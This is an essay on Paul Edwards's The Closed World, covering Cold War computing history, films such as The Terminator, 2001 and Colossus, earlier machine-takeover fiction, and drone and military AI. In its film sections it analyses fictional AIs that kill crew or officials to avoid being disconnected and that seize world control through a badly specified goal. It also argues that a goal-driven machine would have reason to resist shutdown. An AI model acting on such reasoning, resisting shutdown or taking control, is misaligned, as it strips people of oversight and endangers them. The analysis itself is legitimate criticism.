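Edwards's fullest example is James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984). It opens in the Los Angeles of 2029, after a nuclear war. The war was started by Skynet, a computer the military had built to run its nuclear defenses, because it had come to treat everybody as an enemy, Americans included. The survivors live in bunkers and come out at night to fight the machines that now rule the planet. The machines send a Terminator, a robot covered in living flesh, back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress whose future son will lead the resistance. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Kyle fathers the son and dies, and Sarah crushes the Terminator in a metal press in an automated factory.

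Almost all of this happens indoors, in cars, or in streets and alleys at night. In 2029 nothing stands above ground except rubble and charred machines, and people in the bunkers use dead television sets as fireplaces. Edwards finds only two scenes in a natural setting. In one, Sarah and Kyle rest for a few hours in a wooded area, and in the other, at the end, Sarah drives toward the mountains of Mexico. He sees this as typical of closed-world drama, in which the last refuge, if there is one, is the green world. He finds a trace of the green world even in the dogs, which can sense a Terminator that people mistake for a man. Edwards sees dogs as a link between people and the wild.

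The Terminator is a caricature of the ideal soldier. It never sleeps, follows its orders perfectly and exists only to carry them out. Some shots show the world through its eyes, tinted red and overlaid with numbers and menus. Kyle resembles it because military discipline has made him single-minded too, and he tells Sarah that "Pain can be controlled." Edwards calls the two "twisted mirror images," because people built intelligent military machines and then had to become mechanical themselves to survive them.

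Sarah goes through the same change during the film. At the beginning she is trying to get a date for Friday night. Kyle teaches her to make explosives, and later, when he is wounded, she orders him to his feet. At the end she is pregnant, carries a large handgun and drives a jeep into an approaching storm. Edwards sees her as a new kind of heroine, a single mother who will raise and train soldiers. In his reading, the film values women more as good fighters than for any traditional bond with emotion or nature. Sarah therefore reaches the green world only after taking on much of the closed world's character.

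Edwards connects all this to the news of the time: Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Computing Initiative with its controversial plans for autonomous weapons, the computer failures at NORAD, and the Nuclear Freeze movement, which wanted to halt the arms race. Robots were spreading in factories and personal computers in offices. He links Sarah's story to record rates of divorce and single motherhood, and to women's growing share of American military jobs, which reached 10 to 13 percent by 1985. Some members of Congress wanted women to make up half of the Air Force.

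Edwards accurately describes these as "resonances." They help to explain why *The Terminator* seemed timely, but they don't show where it came from. Cameron has said that the idea began with a feverish dream in Rome, of a metal figure dragging itself out of a fire. He had the dream before Reagan proposed the missile shield. Genre and budget may also explain the settings more simply. Edwards calls the plot "the standard horror-movie script," and horror films had trapped their characters in dark buildings for decades. Cameron had only about $6.5 million, and a chase through empty streets at night is cheaper to film than a war in 2029.

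The literary scholar Paul Brians (1995) agrees with Edwards that the film is about nuclear war, but his *Terminator vs. Terminator* poses a stronger challenge to Edwards's reading. Brians took the film to be a survivalist fantasy that treats nuclear war as inevitable and presents skill at personal violence as people's only hope. He did not find Sarah a "pillar of strength," and he cites another critic, Margaret Goscilo, who thought Sarah merely passed male power from her lover to her son. Edwards wrote that the militarized history of cyberspace could serve as a cautionary tale, but Brians recalls that the mostly young audience in his theater cheered for the Terminator.

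The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), partly supports both critics. Brians welcomes Sarah's attempt to prevent the war as a reply to the fatalism of the first film. But she tries to do it by destroying the microchips that one scientist has been studying, as though that would stop a government from building Skynet. Brians points out that nobody could have stopped the spread of the atomic bomb that way.

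### HAL, WarGames and cyberspace

In *The Closed World*, Edwards divides fiction's thinking machines into embodied ones, such as robots and androids, and disembodied ones. Leaver (2006), a doctoral thesis on artificial beings in fiction and film, quotes his description of HAL, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), as the "perfect representative of disembodied artificial intelligence." HAL speaks in a calm voice from no particular place and watches the crew through cameras throughout the ship. Edwards says such machines often have "the invisible gaze of panoptic power." The phrase comes from Foucault's account of a prison designed so that a guard could be watching any prisoner at any time.

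Leaver thinks Edwards has misread both Foucault and HAL. Foucault's prisoners police themselves because somebody might be watching, whereas HAL really is watching. HAL also has a body, the ship, and uses a small repair vehicle as a limb to kill the astronaut Frank Poole. When the last astronaut, Dave Bowman, starts to disconnect it, HAL pleads in a panic, although Bowman is only cutting it off from the ship, not erasing its information. Leaver's point affects Edwards's categories more than his account of the setting, because a sealed ship controlled by the enemy is still a closed world.

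The Cold War is hard to find in Kubrick's film, though. It is more prominent in the sequel, *2010* (1984), where Soviet and American astronauts have to work together while a crisis on Earth threatens to become a nuclear war. Edwards observes that this film attributes HAL's killings to mental illness. A scientist cures the computer by erasing its traumatic memories, and HAL then sacrifices itself for the crew.

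Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, which he wrote alongside the film, explains HAL's killings differently, and Ower's *Manacle-Forged Minds* examines that explanation. HAL's basic purpose is to provide true information, but its superiors have ordered it to hide the real aim of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. It tries to cut the radio link with Earth, where the controllers remind it of the conflict, and kills Poole to conceal what it has done. When Bowman threatens to disconnect it, HAL tries to kill everyone else. Its designers had never told it that disconnection was reversible. On this account, HAL kills because people gave it contradictory instructions. Edwards could easily accept this, since the order to hide the voyage's aim came from a government keeping a secret, and Clarke blames the "twin gods of Security and National Interest."

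Of these films, *WarGames* (1983) draws most directly on the false alarms. Edwards summarizes it as a mixture of real news about teenage hackers, break-ins to Pentagon computers, NORAD's breakdowns and artificial intelligence. A boy who thinks he is playing a computer game sets off an intelligent military computer, which brings American forces to the brink of nuclear war. The control room under Cheyenne Mountain reminds Edwards of the Igloo White center in Thailand. The film's opening also fits his account of military automation, because officials give the job of launching missiles to the computer after many officers fail to launch in a surprise test.

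The ending of *WarGames* fits Edwards's account less well. The computer plays tic-tac-toe against itself until it finds that neither side can win, then runs through its war plans and finds the same. Edwards argues that computer simulation gave Cold War planners an illusion of control, but here a simulation prevents the war. The computer is also not hostile, because it has only been trying to win a game and does not distinguish the game from the war.

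Other stories take the closed world beyond the superpower contest. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), people enter a worldwide computer network as if it were a place. Edwards thinks the green world has lost completely in the novel. Every scene on Earth is set indoors or in dense cities, the only green landscapes are artificial and inside space stations, and corporations have replaced nations as the main powers. Edwards also discusses the biological androids of *Blade Runner* (1982) as a form of the cyborg.

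### Colossus and its instructions

The plot of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is closer to Edwards's history than that of any other film of its time. Edwards links it with other films in *The Closed World*, as Tech Monitor noted in its review. In the film, the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear weapons so that emotion will not affect any decision to use them. Its designer, Charles Forbin, switches it on inside a mountain in Colorado, where it has its own defenses and receives data from more than 100,000 remote sensors.

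Colossus immediately detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection. The two machines develop a language nobody else can read. When the president and the Soviet premier cut the line, each computer launches a missile, and one destroys a Soviet oil refinery and the town around it before the leaders restore the connection. The machines then merge and rule the world by threatening to use their nuclear weapons.

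An essay called *Colossus*, on a University of Southern California website, reads the film much as Edwards would. It treats the computer's tyranny as an outgrowth of the same "logics of automation and control" that kept the American war machine running in Vietnam. It also criticizes the film for letting the scientists, especially Forbin, escape blame. A political reading explains why a government would hand its weapons to a machine, and why the machine sits in a mountain and watches the whole planet. It also explains the merger, since Edwards describes the two nuclear forces as a single tightly coupled system, and in the film they literally become one.

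However, the film also supports a different reading, in which the designers' mistake was the goal they gave the computer. Colossus becomes dangerous by doing its job, without breaking down or being tampered with by an enemy. *Science Fiction Filmsite*, a University of Michigan site, contrasts the film with *Gog* (1954), in which the Russians sabotage a military base's computer so that it attacks its makers. In its final broadcast, Colossus announces, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." It adds that man is his own worst enemy and that it will restrain him.

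Suppose that free nations run a 1 percent risk of nuclear war every year. The chance of at least one war in a century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A ruler who could detect and punish every hostile move might bring that close to zero. If a machine compares possible futures only by their risk of war, because nobody included freedom in the comparison, it will prefer the one in which it rules. Colossus tells Forbin, "If you obey me, you will survive," before Forbin protests that he wants to be free. The writer Cynthia Scott draws the same conclusion in a short piece for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, arguing that the computer must be able to control humanity to guarantee peace, because humanity causes wars.

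The killings also follow from the goal. In *Colossus and the Singularity*, a long post to a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, Jim Fehlinger (2001) points out that each one is a response to something people have done. Colossus launches its missile after the leaders cut the line. It has two programmers shot after they try to overload its processors, and it sets off two warheads in their silos after officials try to sabotage the missiles. A machine cannot prevent wars once people have shut it down, so it would have a reason to resist them even if it had no wish for power.

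Fehlinger granted that a film critic would probably see a parable of Cold War paranoia or of dehumanized bureaucracy, but he took the computer at face value, as a machine that improves itself faster and faster. In the film, a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds finishes in 6.45. Forbin tells the president that Colossus has become about 200 times more powerful, and in the same report says he has no complaints. Later Colossus designs a larger successor for the island of Crete and orders the removal of the half million people who live there. Fehlinger also observed that neither government could have prevented the outcome, since each was building its own machine in secret.

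Leaver considers the idea that Colossus is simply fulfilling its original goal, but objects that its plan for taking power and its design for a greater machine show real creative thought. They do, but this is consistent with the idea, because a machine can be inventive about how to reach a goal its designers stated badly. An inventive machine would also do more damage than a stupid one with the same goal.

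A bad goal does not easily explain everything in the film. Colossus boasts that it is "vastly superior to humans" and predicts that they will come to love it, which sounds more like a dictator than a badly instructed tool. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), as Dellinger summarizes it in *The Colossus Trilogy* (2019), the computer's job is to react automatically to a nuclear attack on the United States of North America. Strategists valued guaranteed retaliation because they expected it to deter an attack. The film's Colossus pursues the deeper purpose, preventing war, and applies it to its own side as well. The bad-goal reading identifies the gap between retaliating and preventing war, but it does not explain why anybody wanted a machine to give the order to retaliate.

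The two readings differ on which decision was the mistake. If the designers had told Colossus to respect freedom, Edwards would still object that a government had handed its weapons to a computer. If Colossus had only been able to give advice, its goal would have been just as bad, but the president could have ignored the advice. The plot needs both mistakes. Neither reading has to be what Jones or the filmmakers intended. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI*, a survey of what films and television shows imply about AI, includes an imagined protest from Jones that only this particular computer is a fascist.

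### Before the Cold War

Forbin says that Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) ought to be required reading for scientists. Brians likewise puts both Skynet and Colossus in a long line of creations that turn on their creators. The takeover story therefore predates the Cold War, and Edwards does not claim otherwise. He mentions the "love-hate relations of previous ages with their machines" and argues that computers have added something more. Comparing the later films with older stories still helps to identify which features of the films need a Cold War explanation.

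In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveler finds a country whose people have destroyed all their more recent machines. A scholar had persuaded them that machines were evolving much faster than living things and would one day dominate humanity. He thought this could happen without a revolt, because people already spent their lives feeding and repairing machines, and each improvement made machines harder to do without. Butler got the idea from Darwin and from industry, and his machines need neither an army nor a command center.

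Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot," is about labor. A company on an island makes artificial workers from living matter and sells them around the world. Governments also arm them as soldiers. After a scientist alters some of them to be more like people, the robots rise up and kill every human but one. The last managers hold out in a house behind an electric fence until the power fails. This siege in an enclosed space is the defining action of Edwards's closed world, but Čapek, who was Czech, wrote it just after the First World War.

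The escape to nature is also older than the Cold War. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in underground cells and depend on a worldwide machine for everything. When it breaks down they die, and the only hope is a few outcasts living on the surface. So an enclosed setting and a green refuge are weak evidence that a story reflects Cold War politics.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) anticipates *Colossus* in more detail. Its robots follow a directive to serve and obey people and "guard men from harm," so they forbid driving, sharp tools and any hobby that might cause an injury, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor's discoveries had led to a war that devastated his planet, and he built the robots in the hope of making war impossible. A central machine on that planet directs all of them. The story appeared four months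 after Truman announced his doctrine and years before anyone designed SAGE. In a 1991 interview, Williamson said that the atomic bomb had just begun to haunt people when he wrote the story, but he traced its emotional force to his overprotected childhood. The idea that a machine could ruin human life by carrying out a kindly instruction did not depend on military computers.

The Cold War did change what the machine looked like and what it could do. According to *Computers in Fiction*, an essay on the literary historian H. Bruce Franklin's website, writers mostly imagined thinking machines in human form until the huge digital computers of the 1940s appeared. In an 1879 story by Edward Page Mitchell, the machine fits inside the head of a man who comes to run the Russian empire. Colossus fills a mountain and can destroy a town without moving, whereas Čapek's robots have to fight their way into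 a house. The superpower contest also added a second machine on the other side. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), which Ower discusses with *2001*, American, Russian and Chinese war computers merge and kill everyone except five people, whom they keep alive inside the machine to torture.

Above all, the Cold War gave writers a real system to refer to. Butler and Čapek had to invent the circumstances in which machines could overpower people, and Williamson had to bring his machines from another planet. Cameron's soldier can say that Skynet was built for SAC and NORAD, and by 1984 much of the audience knew that computers at both had already given false warnings of a Soviet attack.

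## How well does the thesis hold up as history?

Reviewers mostly accepted what Edwards wrote about contracts and command centers. They had more doubts about the larger argument he built on them, that SAGE, psychology, AI and *The Terminator* all belong to one story.

Reviews came from several fields. Andy Pickering (1996), a sociologist of science, reviewed the book for the history of science journal *Isis*, and Weiss (1998) wrote a six-page review in *Minds and Machines*, a journal on AI and philosophy. Talbott called Edwards a "lonely pathbreaker." In a notice for Westwick's *Selected Bibliography* (1997), Jon Guice welcomed the book as a counterpoint to a literature that was "almost entirely internalist," meaning that its writers took their questions from the engineers.

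Flood (1997) recommended the book to the computer industry as an account of where the industry's money had come from, but thought readers could "take or leave" the larger picture. He also said that SAGE was never meant to work, a stronger claim than Edwards makes. Whatever the Air Force's war plans were, the MIT engineers who tested the network over Cape Cod were trying to build a working system.

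The historian Roy Rosenzweig gave the fullest discussion. His *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers* (1998) compared four recent books bearing on the origins of the Internet. He found Edwards more independent than two pairs of writers whose subjects had supported their work. The company whose engineers built ARPANET, the Defense Department network from which the Internet grew, had suggested and helped pay for Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon's popular history of those engineers. Norberg and O'Neill's history of ARPA's computing office had begun as a Defense Department contract. Rosenzweig called Edwards "sometimes brilliant," but found him confusing in places and relentlessly abstract outside the case studies. His main complaint was that Edwards never explains how computing would differ today without defense money, and he asked, "Would we have analog computers on our desks-or none at all?"

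### What historians took from it

In *The History of Information Technology*, a survey of the field, Haigh (2010) describes how retired engineers and computer scientists wrote most of the early histories of computing, and how younger scholars trained in history gradually took over. He names *The Closed World* as one of the few books on the subject to win wide recognition in science studies, the academic study of science and technology as social activities. Most other historians of computing had not followed Edwards's example. Haigh thought outsiders would find most of their work narrow and dry, and noted that they had rarely taken up the interest in language and culture that had spread through the humanities since the 1970s.

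In *Past Calculations*, a review of four new books on computing, Theodore (2018) writes that the idea of merging the social and technical histories of the computer "came of age" with Edwards. Because Edwards treated the computer as a device, a place of social and political activity, and a metaphor at once, scholars of literature and media could write about it too. Theodore thinks the tension between technical and social history had come to look slightly old-fashioned by 2018.

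More recent overviews give the Cold War a smaller part than Edwards did. *Thoughts on the eve of "Rebuilding and Rethinking"* (Haigh, 2022) treats the story of American power built on a military, industrial and academic complex as one of several big stories that historians tell about computing. Haigh says that he and Paul Ceruzzi addressed this story more directly than most of the others in *A New History of Modern Computing* (2021). But they built each chapter around a group of users whose needs changed the technology, and they covered home computers and video games much more than earlier overviews had. Haigh admits that the Soviet Union appears in their book mostly as an "off-stage bogeyman" that justified American spending.

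### What would count against it?

Talbott raised the most serious problem with Edwards's method in a remark he meant as praise. Edwards had hoped to find an intelligible story in the history of computing and had found one. "It could hardly have been otherwise," Talbott wrote, because people put meaning into every tool and institution they make. If a historian is bound to find a coherent story, its coherence is not evidence that it is true.

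Edwards's categories add to this difficulty because they can fit opposite outcomes. He can read a film as a closed-world drama whether it ends in a sealed room or on the road to the mountains, with the green world as a last refuge. He takes the failure of Igloo White as evidence that control was an illusion, but says SAGE still "worked" as industrial policy and as ideology, though it would have failed against bombers. Each reading is plausible, but what happened gives little support to a scheme that would also have fit the opposite.

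Probability makes the point more exactly. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the ratio

P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

One good document can be stronger evidence that military work shaped AI's ideas than a whole chapter of shared metaphors, as an example with invented numbers shows. A SAGE screen resembles a simulated table of blocks. Suppose the chance of finding this resemblance is 90 percent if military work shaped AI's ideas and 80 percent if it did not, since any programmer with a small computer would use a simplified map. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so someone who started at even odds should move only to 53 percent. Now suppose a historian finds a letter in which a researcher says he designed his program to imitate an air-defense center. If the chance of finding such a letter is 30 percent when the hypothesis is true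 and 1 percent when it is false, the ratio is 30, and even odds become 97 percent.

Timing is weak evidence that the Cold War shaped a development in computing, because almost everything in American computing from 1947 to 1989, including the first spreadsheets, happened during the Cold War.

Some of Edwards's claims are specific enough to test. Rosenzweig reports that Edwards thinks engineers moved from analog to digital computers because digital machines suited centralized command and control, not because they were inherently better. Haigh cites research by James Small showing that analog computers remained in wide use into the 1960s, which partly supports Edwards because it shows that the digital victory was neither immediate nor obvious. But if command and control was the main reason, customers with no interest in it should have had little reason to go digital. One of the first to do so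 was Lyons, a British company best known for its teashops. To automate its paperwork, Lyons built its own digital computer, modeled on one at Cambridge University, and put it into service in late 1951. Offices had their own reason to choose digital machines, because an analog machine represents a number by something like a voltage, which is good enough for aiming a gun but not for a payroll, where the sums have to be exact.

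It is harder to say what would refute the claim that a shared vision of control moved officials to buy these systems. Private papers in which generals described SAGE purely as a way to protect their budgets would count against it, and so would evidence that the offices buying command systems had no shared idea of what the systems were for. Volmar's history of SAGE provides some evidence of the latter.

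Talbott pointed to an older source for the closed world, the mathematicians and logicians who had made their subjects into precise, self-contained abstract systems before SAGE. He meant this to deepen Edwards's story, but it also works as a rival explanation, because a programmer could have learned to think in closed systems from a logic textbook.

### Customers, users and protesters

A historian who looks mainly at military projects will see other influences less clearly, the largest of which is business. According to Haigh, the main market for computers from the mid-1950s was administration, in companies and in government. The computers sold there descended most directly from punched-card machines, which IBM had been selling for decades. IBM was a defense contractor with an enormous contract for SAGE, but it was also an established office-machine company, which is easier to miss in a history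 that starts with SAGE.

The hobbyists who built personal computers in the 1970s fit the thesis only partly. They depended on cheap chips, and Haigh notes that the Minuteman nuclear missiles had driven fundamental advances in small, reliable electronics. But the microprocessor was originally meant for a pocket calculator, and the hobbyists decided for themselves how to use the parts that the military had helped make available.

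Rosenzweig's account of ARPANET shows how one project can have both military and civilian origins. Hafner and Lyon insisted that the network had "nothing to do with supporting or surviving war." In 1966 Bob Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted to link three computers because each had its own terminal and commands. But in 1964 Paul Baran of RAND had described a network that could survive a nuclear attack. It had no center, and it broke each message into pieces that could travel by different routes. Lawrence Roberts, whom Taylor brought in to oversee ARPANET, later said he had learned from Baran's reports how to route data.

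People then used ARPANET in ways that neither Taylor nor Baran had planned. In the fall of 1971 it carried barely 2 percent of the traffic it could handle. The next year the engineer Ray Tomlinson, working on his own, wrote a program for sending mail between computers, and within another year mail made up three-quarters of the traffic. Some defense officials disliked the network because it might let subordinates send messages without their commanders' approval.

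Rosenzweig also thinks Edwards neglects the people who resisted the closed world. In April 1969, 8,000 students and faculty at Stanford voted to commend protesters for drawing attention to the research at the Stanford Research Institute. Six months later the institute became one end of ARPANET's first successful connection. At MIT's AI laboratory, the programmer Richard Stallman fought the use of passwords until the Defense Department threatened to cut the machine off from the network. *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which made the war room famous, also made the idea of controlling a nuclear war look absurd.

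Rosenzweig does not want to replace the Cold War with the 1960s as an explanation, though. During MIT's March 4, 1969 strike over military research, most students and faculty spent the day in their laboratories and classes as usual. Many of the bearded graduate students who wrote ARPANET's standards were willing to take the Pentagon's money.

### Turner's informal laboratories

In the winter of 1964, Berkeley students hung punched computer cards around their necks in protest because they felt the university treated them as data. Thirty years later, writers were promising that computer networks would create free and equal communities. Turner, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), explains the change through Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog* from 1968 for young people leaving the cities to live in communes. The catalog listed deerskin jackets alongside Hewlett-Packard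 calculators and the writings of Norbert Wiener.

Turner argues that the counterculture owed more to military research than its members admitted. In the laboratories of the Second World War and the big engineering projects of the Cold War, scientists, soldiers, technicians and administrators had worked together across ranks and disciplines, and had begun to describe institutions and societies as systems of information. Many of the young people who rejected the bombs adopted this way of talking. Rosenzweig had set the closed world of defense against the open world of the counterculture, but Turner shows that part of the counterculture came out of the defense world.

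This is a problem for Edwards because the same picture of the world could fit different politics. Edwards ties the idea of the globe as a single system of information to surveillance and command. Turner writes that the same idea comforted people who had grown up under the threat of nuclear war, because they saw in it the possibility of global harmony. If the image could appeal to both generals and commune members, historians can't infer someone's purposes from it alone. Cohen-Cole's history of the ideal of the "open mind" raises a similar problem in psychology.

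Edwards has a good answer for SAGE. Designers who argue as equals can still produce a system whose operators have to follow a fixed procedure. Turner's account also depends on the military origins, since it begins in the laboratories. Edwards's answer works less well for early AI, because the researchers were writing programs largely for themselves, with no operator to command.

### The British comparison

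AI in Britain had a different funding history, so it offers a rough test of how much American military money mattered to the ideas.

In 1948 Alan Turing wrote a report called *Intelligent Machinery* for the National Physical Laboratory, a civilian government laboratory. He suggested that a thinking machine might start by playing games such as chess, learning or translating languages, or working on cryptography or mathematics. He favored games and cryptography because they needed little contact with the outside world, and a machine without eyes or limbs could not learn much from ordinary life. Microworlds rest on the same reasoning, which Turing wrote down ten years before ARPA was founded.

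Donald Michie had been a codebreaker with Turing during the war, and they had talked about chess-playing machines. Around 1960 he built a device from about 300 matchboxes that learned tic-tac-toe. Each box stood for a position, and the colored beads inside stood for possible moves. Michie chose each move by drawing a bead at random. After a win he added beads for the moves he had drawn, and after a loss he took beads out, so good moves became more likely. In the 1960s he founded an AI group at the University of Edinburgh, which relied heavily on funding from Britain's civilian Science Research Council. By 1973 its robot, Freddy, could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and put them together. Freddy's task was a small, controlled domain, much like the blocks at MIT.

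The same council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field. In his 1973 report he approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he found the work on robots meant to connect the two disappointing. Methods that succeeded in small domains failed in larger ones because the number of possibilities exploded. The council cut its support, and British AI shrank to a few universities. ARPA's three main laboratories came under pressure in the same years but kept most of their money.

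The comparison suggests that sponsors affected the size and survival of AI groups much more than the problems they chose. It is an imperfect test because the British work was not free of military or American influence. Turing and Michie had both worked in wartime intelligence, and the Ministry of Supply, which bought equipment for the armed forces, paid for the computer that Turing later used at Manchester. By the 1960s, British researchers were also reading American papers. Turing's report is the best evidence because it came before all the American programs. It counts against the idea that American command systems gave AI its form, but not against the broader idea that war work encouraged people to think about intelligent machines.

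The difference was much greater in the computer industry. Rosenzweig says massive government support enabled American computer research to destroy its mostly British competition. Haigh notes that the British government merged almost the whole national industry into one company, ICL, in the 1960s, although historians now question accounts that treat this as national decline.

### Strong, moderate and weak versions

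Edwards's best defense is that he was correcting a real omission. He objected to historians who took "at face value the public postures of funding agencies." Rosenzweig observes that Norberg and O'Neill never discuss how the armed forces used computers in combat in Vietnam, though the war coincided with the heyday of the ARPA programs they describe. Historians who ask only what the engineers wanted can't explain why so much money was available.

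Edwards also had stronger evidence than resemblance for some of the links he drew between computing and the military. In a 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers, Licklider illustrated the problem of slow machines by asking readers to imagine directing a battle with one. In 1978 he and a colleague wrote that "both interactive computing and networking had their origins in the SAGE system." Licklider had taken part in these developments, so his account of their origins is evidence of a causal link, although he was also promoting computer networks to the armed forces at the time.

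In its strong version, the thesis is that Cold War politics determined the form of computers, cognitive psychology and AI, which would otherwise have been fundamentally different. Some of Edwards's boldest sentences can be read this way. Lyons's computer, Turing's report and the telephone company's research on listeners are all evidence against this version.

A weak version of the thesis is only that the Cold War was the setting for computing research, that the armed forces paid for much of the work, and that people borrowed images from one field for another. This is true, but hardly any historian would dispute it, and much the same could be said of jet aircraft.

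A moderate version of the thesis holds up, close to Edwards's claim in his essay on cyberspace that military priorities played "a major role in the general direction" of American computer research. Military sponsors decided which projects grew large, and their needs brought real-time computing, interactive displays and long-distance data links into use earlier than civilian customers probably would have. The case is strongest for the computers of the 1950s, and Haigh calls SAGE the single most important project in the development of computer technology. In psychology, the moderate version accounts for many of the techniques and careers, but not the choice between behaviorism and the study of mental states. In AI before the 1980s, it accounts for the size of the leading laboratories and who was chosen to run them. The clearest military source for an idea in AI is still Newell's abandoned plan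 to model air-defense crews.

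## Does the closed-world reading fit drones and autonomous weapons?

Edwards published *The Closed World* five years before the United States first fired a missile from a drone in combat. Later scholars of remote and automated warfare make many similar observations, though only some of them drew on his work. His idea fits the offices where people still choose targets from a simplified picture of a distant place and may not notice when the picture is wrong. It fits poorly with the cheap drones that soldiers fly near the front in Ukraine.

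### The line from Vietnam

In *Lines of descent*, the geographer Derek Gregory (2012) traces the origins of drone warfare to three innovations in the American air war in Indochina, which the armed forces had not yet combined at the time.

From October 1964 the Air Force flew reconnaissance drones called Lightning Bugs over North Vietnam. They often completed less than half of their planned routes, and analysts could need days to develop and study the film. Pilots of slow Cessnas watched the same district from the air until they knew how many villagers should be in the rice fields. Extra people might be visitors, and missing people might mean that the Viet Cong were recruiting. Analysts now call this "pattern of life" analysis. Igloo White's network of sensors and strike aircraft gave its operators no picture. The officer responsible explained that the sensors only listened, so the planes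 had to spread their bombs over an area.

A single Predator or Reaper drone could stay over a place for 24 hours or more, send live video to crews and analysts in Nevada, Virginia and Qatar, and fire a missile. The average time strike aircraft took to answer a call for help from ground troops fell from 100 minutes at the start of the Vietnam War to about ten in Afghanistan.

The criticism is older than the Predator. Gregory quotes a group of scholars at Cornell University who warned in *Harper's Magazine* in June 1972 that a remote operator would see only "target signatures," that killing would become casual, and that governments would find it easier to go to war.

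Gregory seems to have reached this history independently of Edwards, but through some of the same sources. The notes to the shorter version of his argument, openDemocracy's *The American way of bombing?*, cite books by James Gibson and Paul Dickson that Edwards had also used for Igloo White, but they do not cite Edwards. In a blog post, Geographical Imaginations' *Cloud computing*, Gregory connects SAGE to the electronic battlefield and recommends a chapter by another geographer, Matthew Farish. Because Gregory and Edwards share sources, their agreement counts for less than it would if they had worked from different evidence.

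Gregory's main addition is that the technicians in Thailand watched a line move across a map, but a drone crew can watch a particular person for weeks. He calls the Cessna pilots' knowledge of the villages an odd intimacy, "at once detached and intrusive," and thinks American counterinsurgency still has this character. He also complicates the idea that computers made killing abstract. British bomber crews in the Second World War already saw German cities as colored markers and fires. Remote bombing also appealed to generals before the Cold War and before anyone had a computer to run it. In 1945 General Henry Arnold predicted that planes "with no men in them" might fight the next war.

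### The hunt

In *A Theory of the Drone*, the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou defines the drone's history as that of "an eye turned into a weapon" (quoted in a 2015 New Statesman review). The review reports that between 2004 and 2012 the number of American armed drone patrols increased by 1,200 percent, and drones killed between 2,640 and 3,474 people in Pakistan alone.

Another review, The New Inquiry's *Droning On*, lists the aims Chamayou attributes to the drone system. It would watch a target continuously, see the whole field at once, and combine the video with mobile phone data. It would also keep an archive, so that after a car bomb exploded analysts could go back and see who had planted it. This is close to the total oversight Edwards found in the Cold War control room. But Chamayou's central image is the hunt, in which the hunter follows the prey anywhere and is in no danger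 from it, whereas Edwards's is the siege.

In *Theory of the drone 4*, a summary of the book on his blog Geographical Imaginations, Gregory explains how the hunters choose their targets. President Barack Obama personally approved a list of named people to kill, but most strikes were "signature strikes" on unidentified people whose movements and contacts looked to analysts like those of militants. Gregory and Chamayou both cite the journalist Gareth Porter's objection that analysts counted phone calls and visits to people already on the list, but the count could not show what the calls were about. A man who repaired motorcycles for three listed fighters might be mistaken for a fighter himself.

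Even an accurate method would mistake many people for fighters where fighters are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the 10,000 people in a district are fighters, and the method flags 90 percent of them and 2 percent of everyone else. It flags 90 fighters and 198 other people, so more than two-thirds of the people it flags are not fighters.

Chamayou concludes that drones have replaced counterinsurgency, which tries to win over a population, with the killing of individuals. Gregory thinks this is overstated, since commanders on the ground in Afghanistan kept asking for Predators. He adds that counterinsurgency had its own sealed rooms. During the worst violence in Baghdad, officers "walked" reporters through maps of the city because the streets were too dangerous, which is a good example of a closed world without drones.

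*Manic Pixie Drone War*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, goes further and calls the drone "a defiantly ordinary object," ordinary in the way violence has always been. Gregory makes a similar point more gently, warning that critics can become as fixated on the machine as its promoters are and so neglect the politics around it. This criticism applies less to Edwards than to Chamayou, because Edwards wrote about whole systems of command and the policies they served.

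### Reclosing the world

Of these scholars, Lucy Suchman, a professor at Lancaster University who studies how people work with machines, makes the most direct use of Edwards. Her *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022) applies his term "closed world" to the Pentagon's plans for AI. In her account, the aim of enclosing the globe outlasted the Soviet Union. The armed forces then built so many sensors that nobody could interpret all the data, and officials turned to AI as a way of "reclosing the world."

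She traces the idea through the OODA loop, a diagram famous in the armed forces, created by John Boyd, an Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an enemy plane, works out what it is doing, chooses a response and carries it out, then looks again. Whoever goes through the loop faster can act before the opponent has understood the last move. Boyd thought orientation mattered most, because how pilots interpret what they see depends on their training and experience.

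Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, used the loop to argue for AI while co-chairing a national commission on the technology. He said the aim was to make sure that "the commander's perceived reality equals actual reality," and that AI tools would be right more often than people trying to understand a flood of data. Suchman objects to the underlying assumption that the world is out there sending signals that the armed forces need only read correctly. Armies change what they observe. If a raid kills a man's brothers and he joins the insurgents, the army's next observations will correctly show that he is an enemy, but not that the raid made him one.

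Suchman's argument goes beyond Edwards, who mainly described systems that missed what was happening. She describes systems that help produce the enemies they then detect. Her claim is plausible but hard to measure. The counterinsurgency experts David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum argued in 2009 that each civilian death in Pakistan brought militants new recruits. A later statistical study by Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found that drone strikes between 2007 and 2011 reduced militant activity in the region. Both could be true, since a strike can disrupt a group for a few months and still bring it recruits for years.

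Suchman's evidence shows more about what officials wanted than about what they built. The Pentagon's plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control would link every service's sensors and weapons, so that software could help commanders find targets and choose weapons. In April 2021 an admiral responsible for explaining the strategy admitted that "We're still working to define it." The Army, Navy and Air Force were running separate experiments, and lawsuits had held up a $10 billion contract for shared computing. Volmar found much the same in the command systems of the 1950s.

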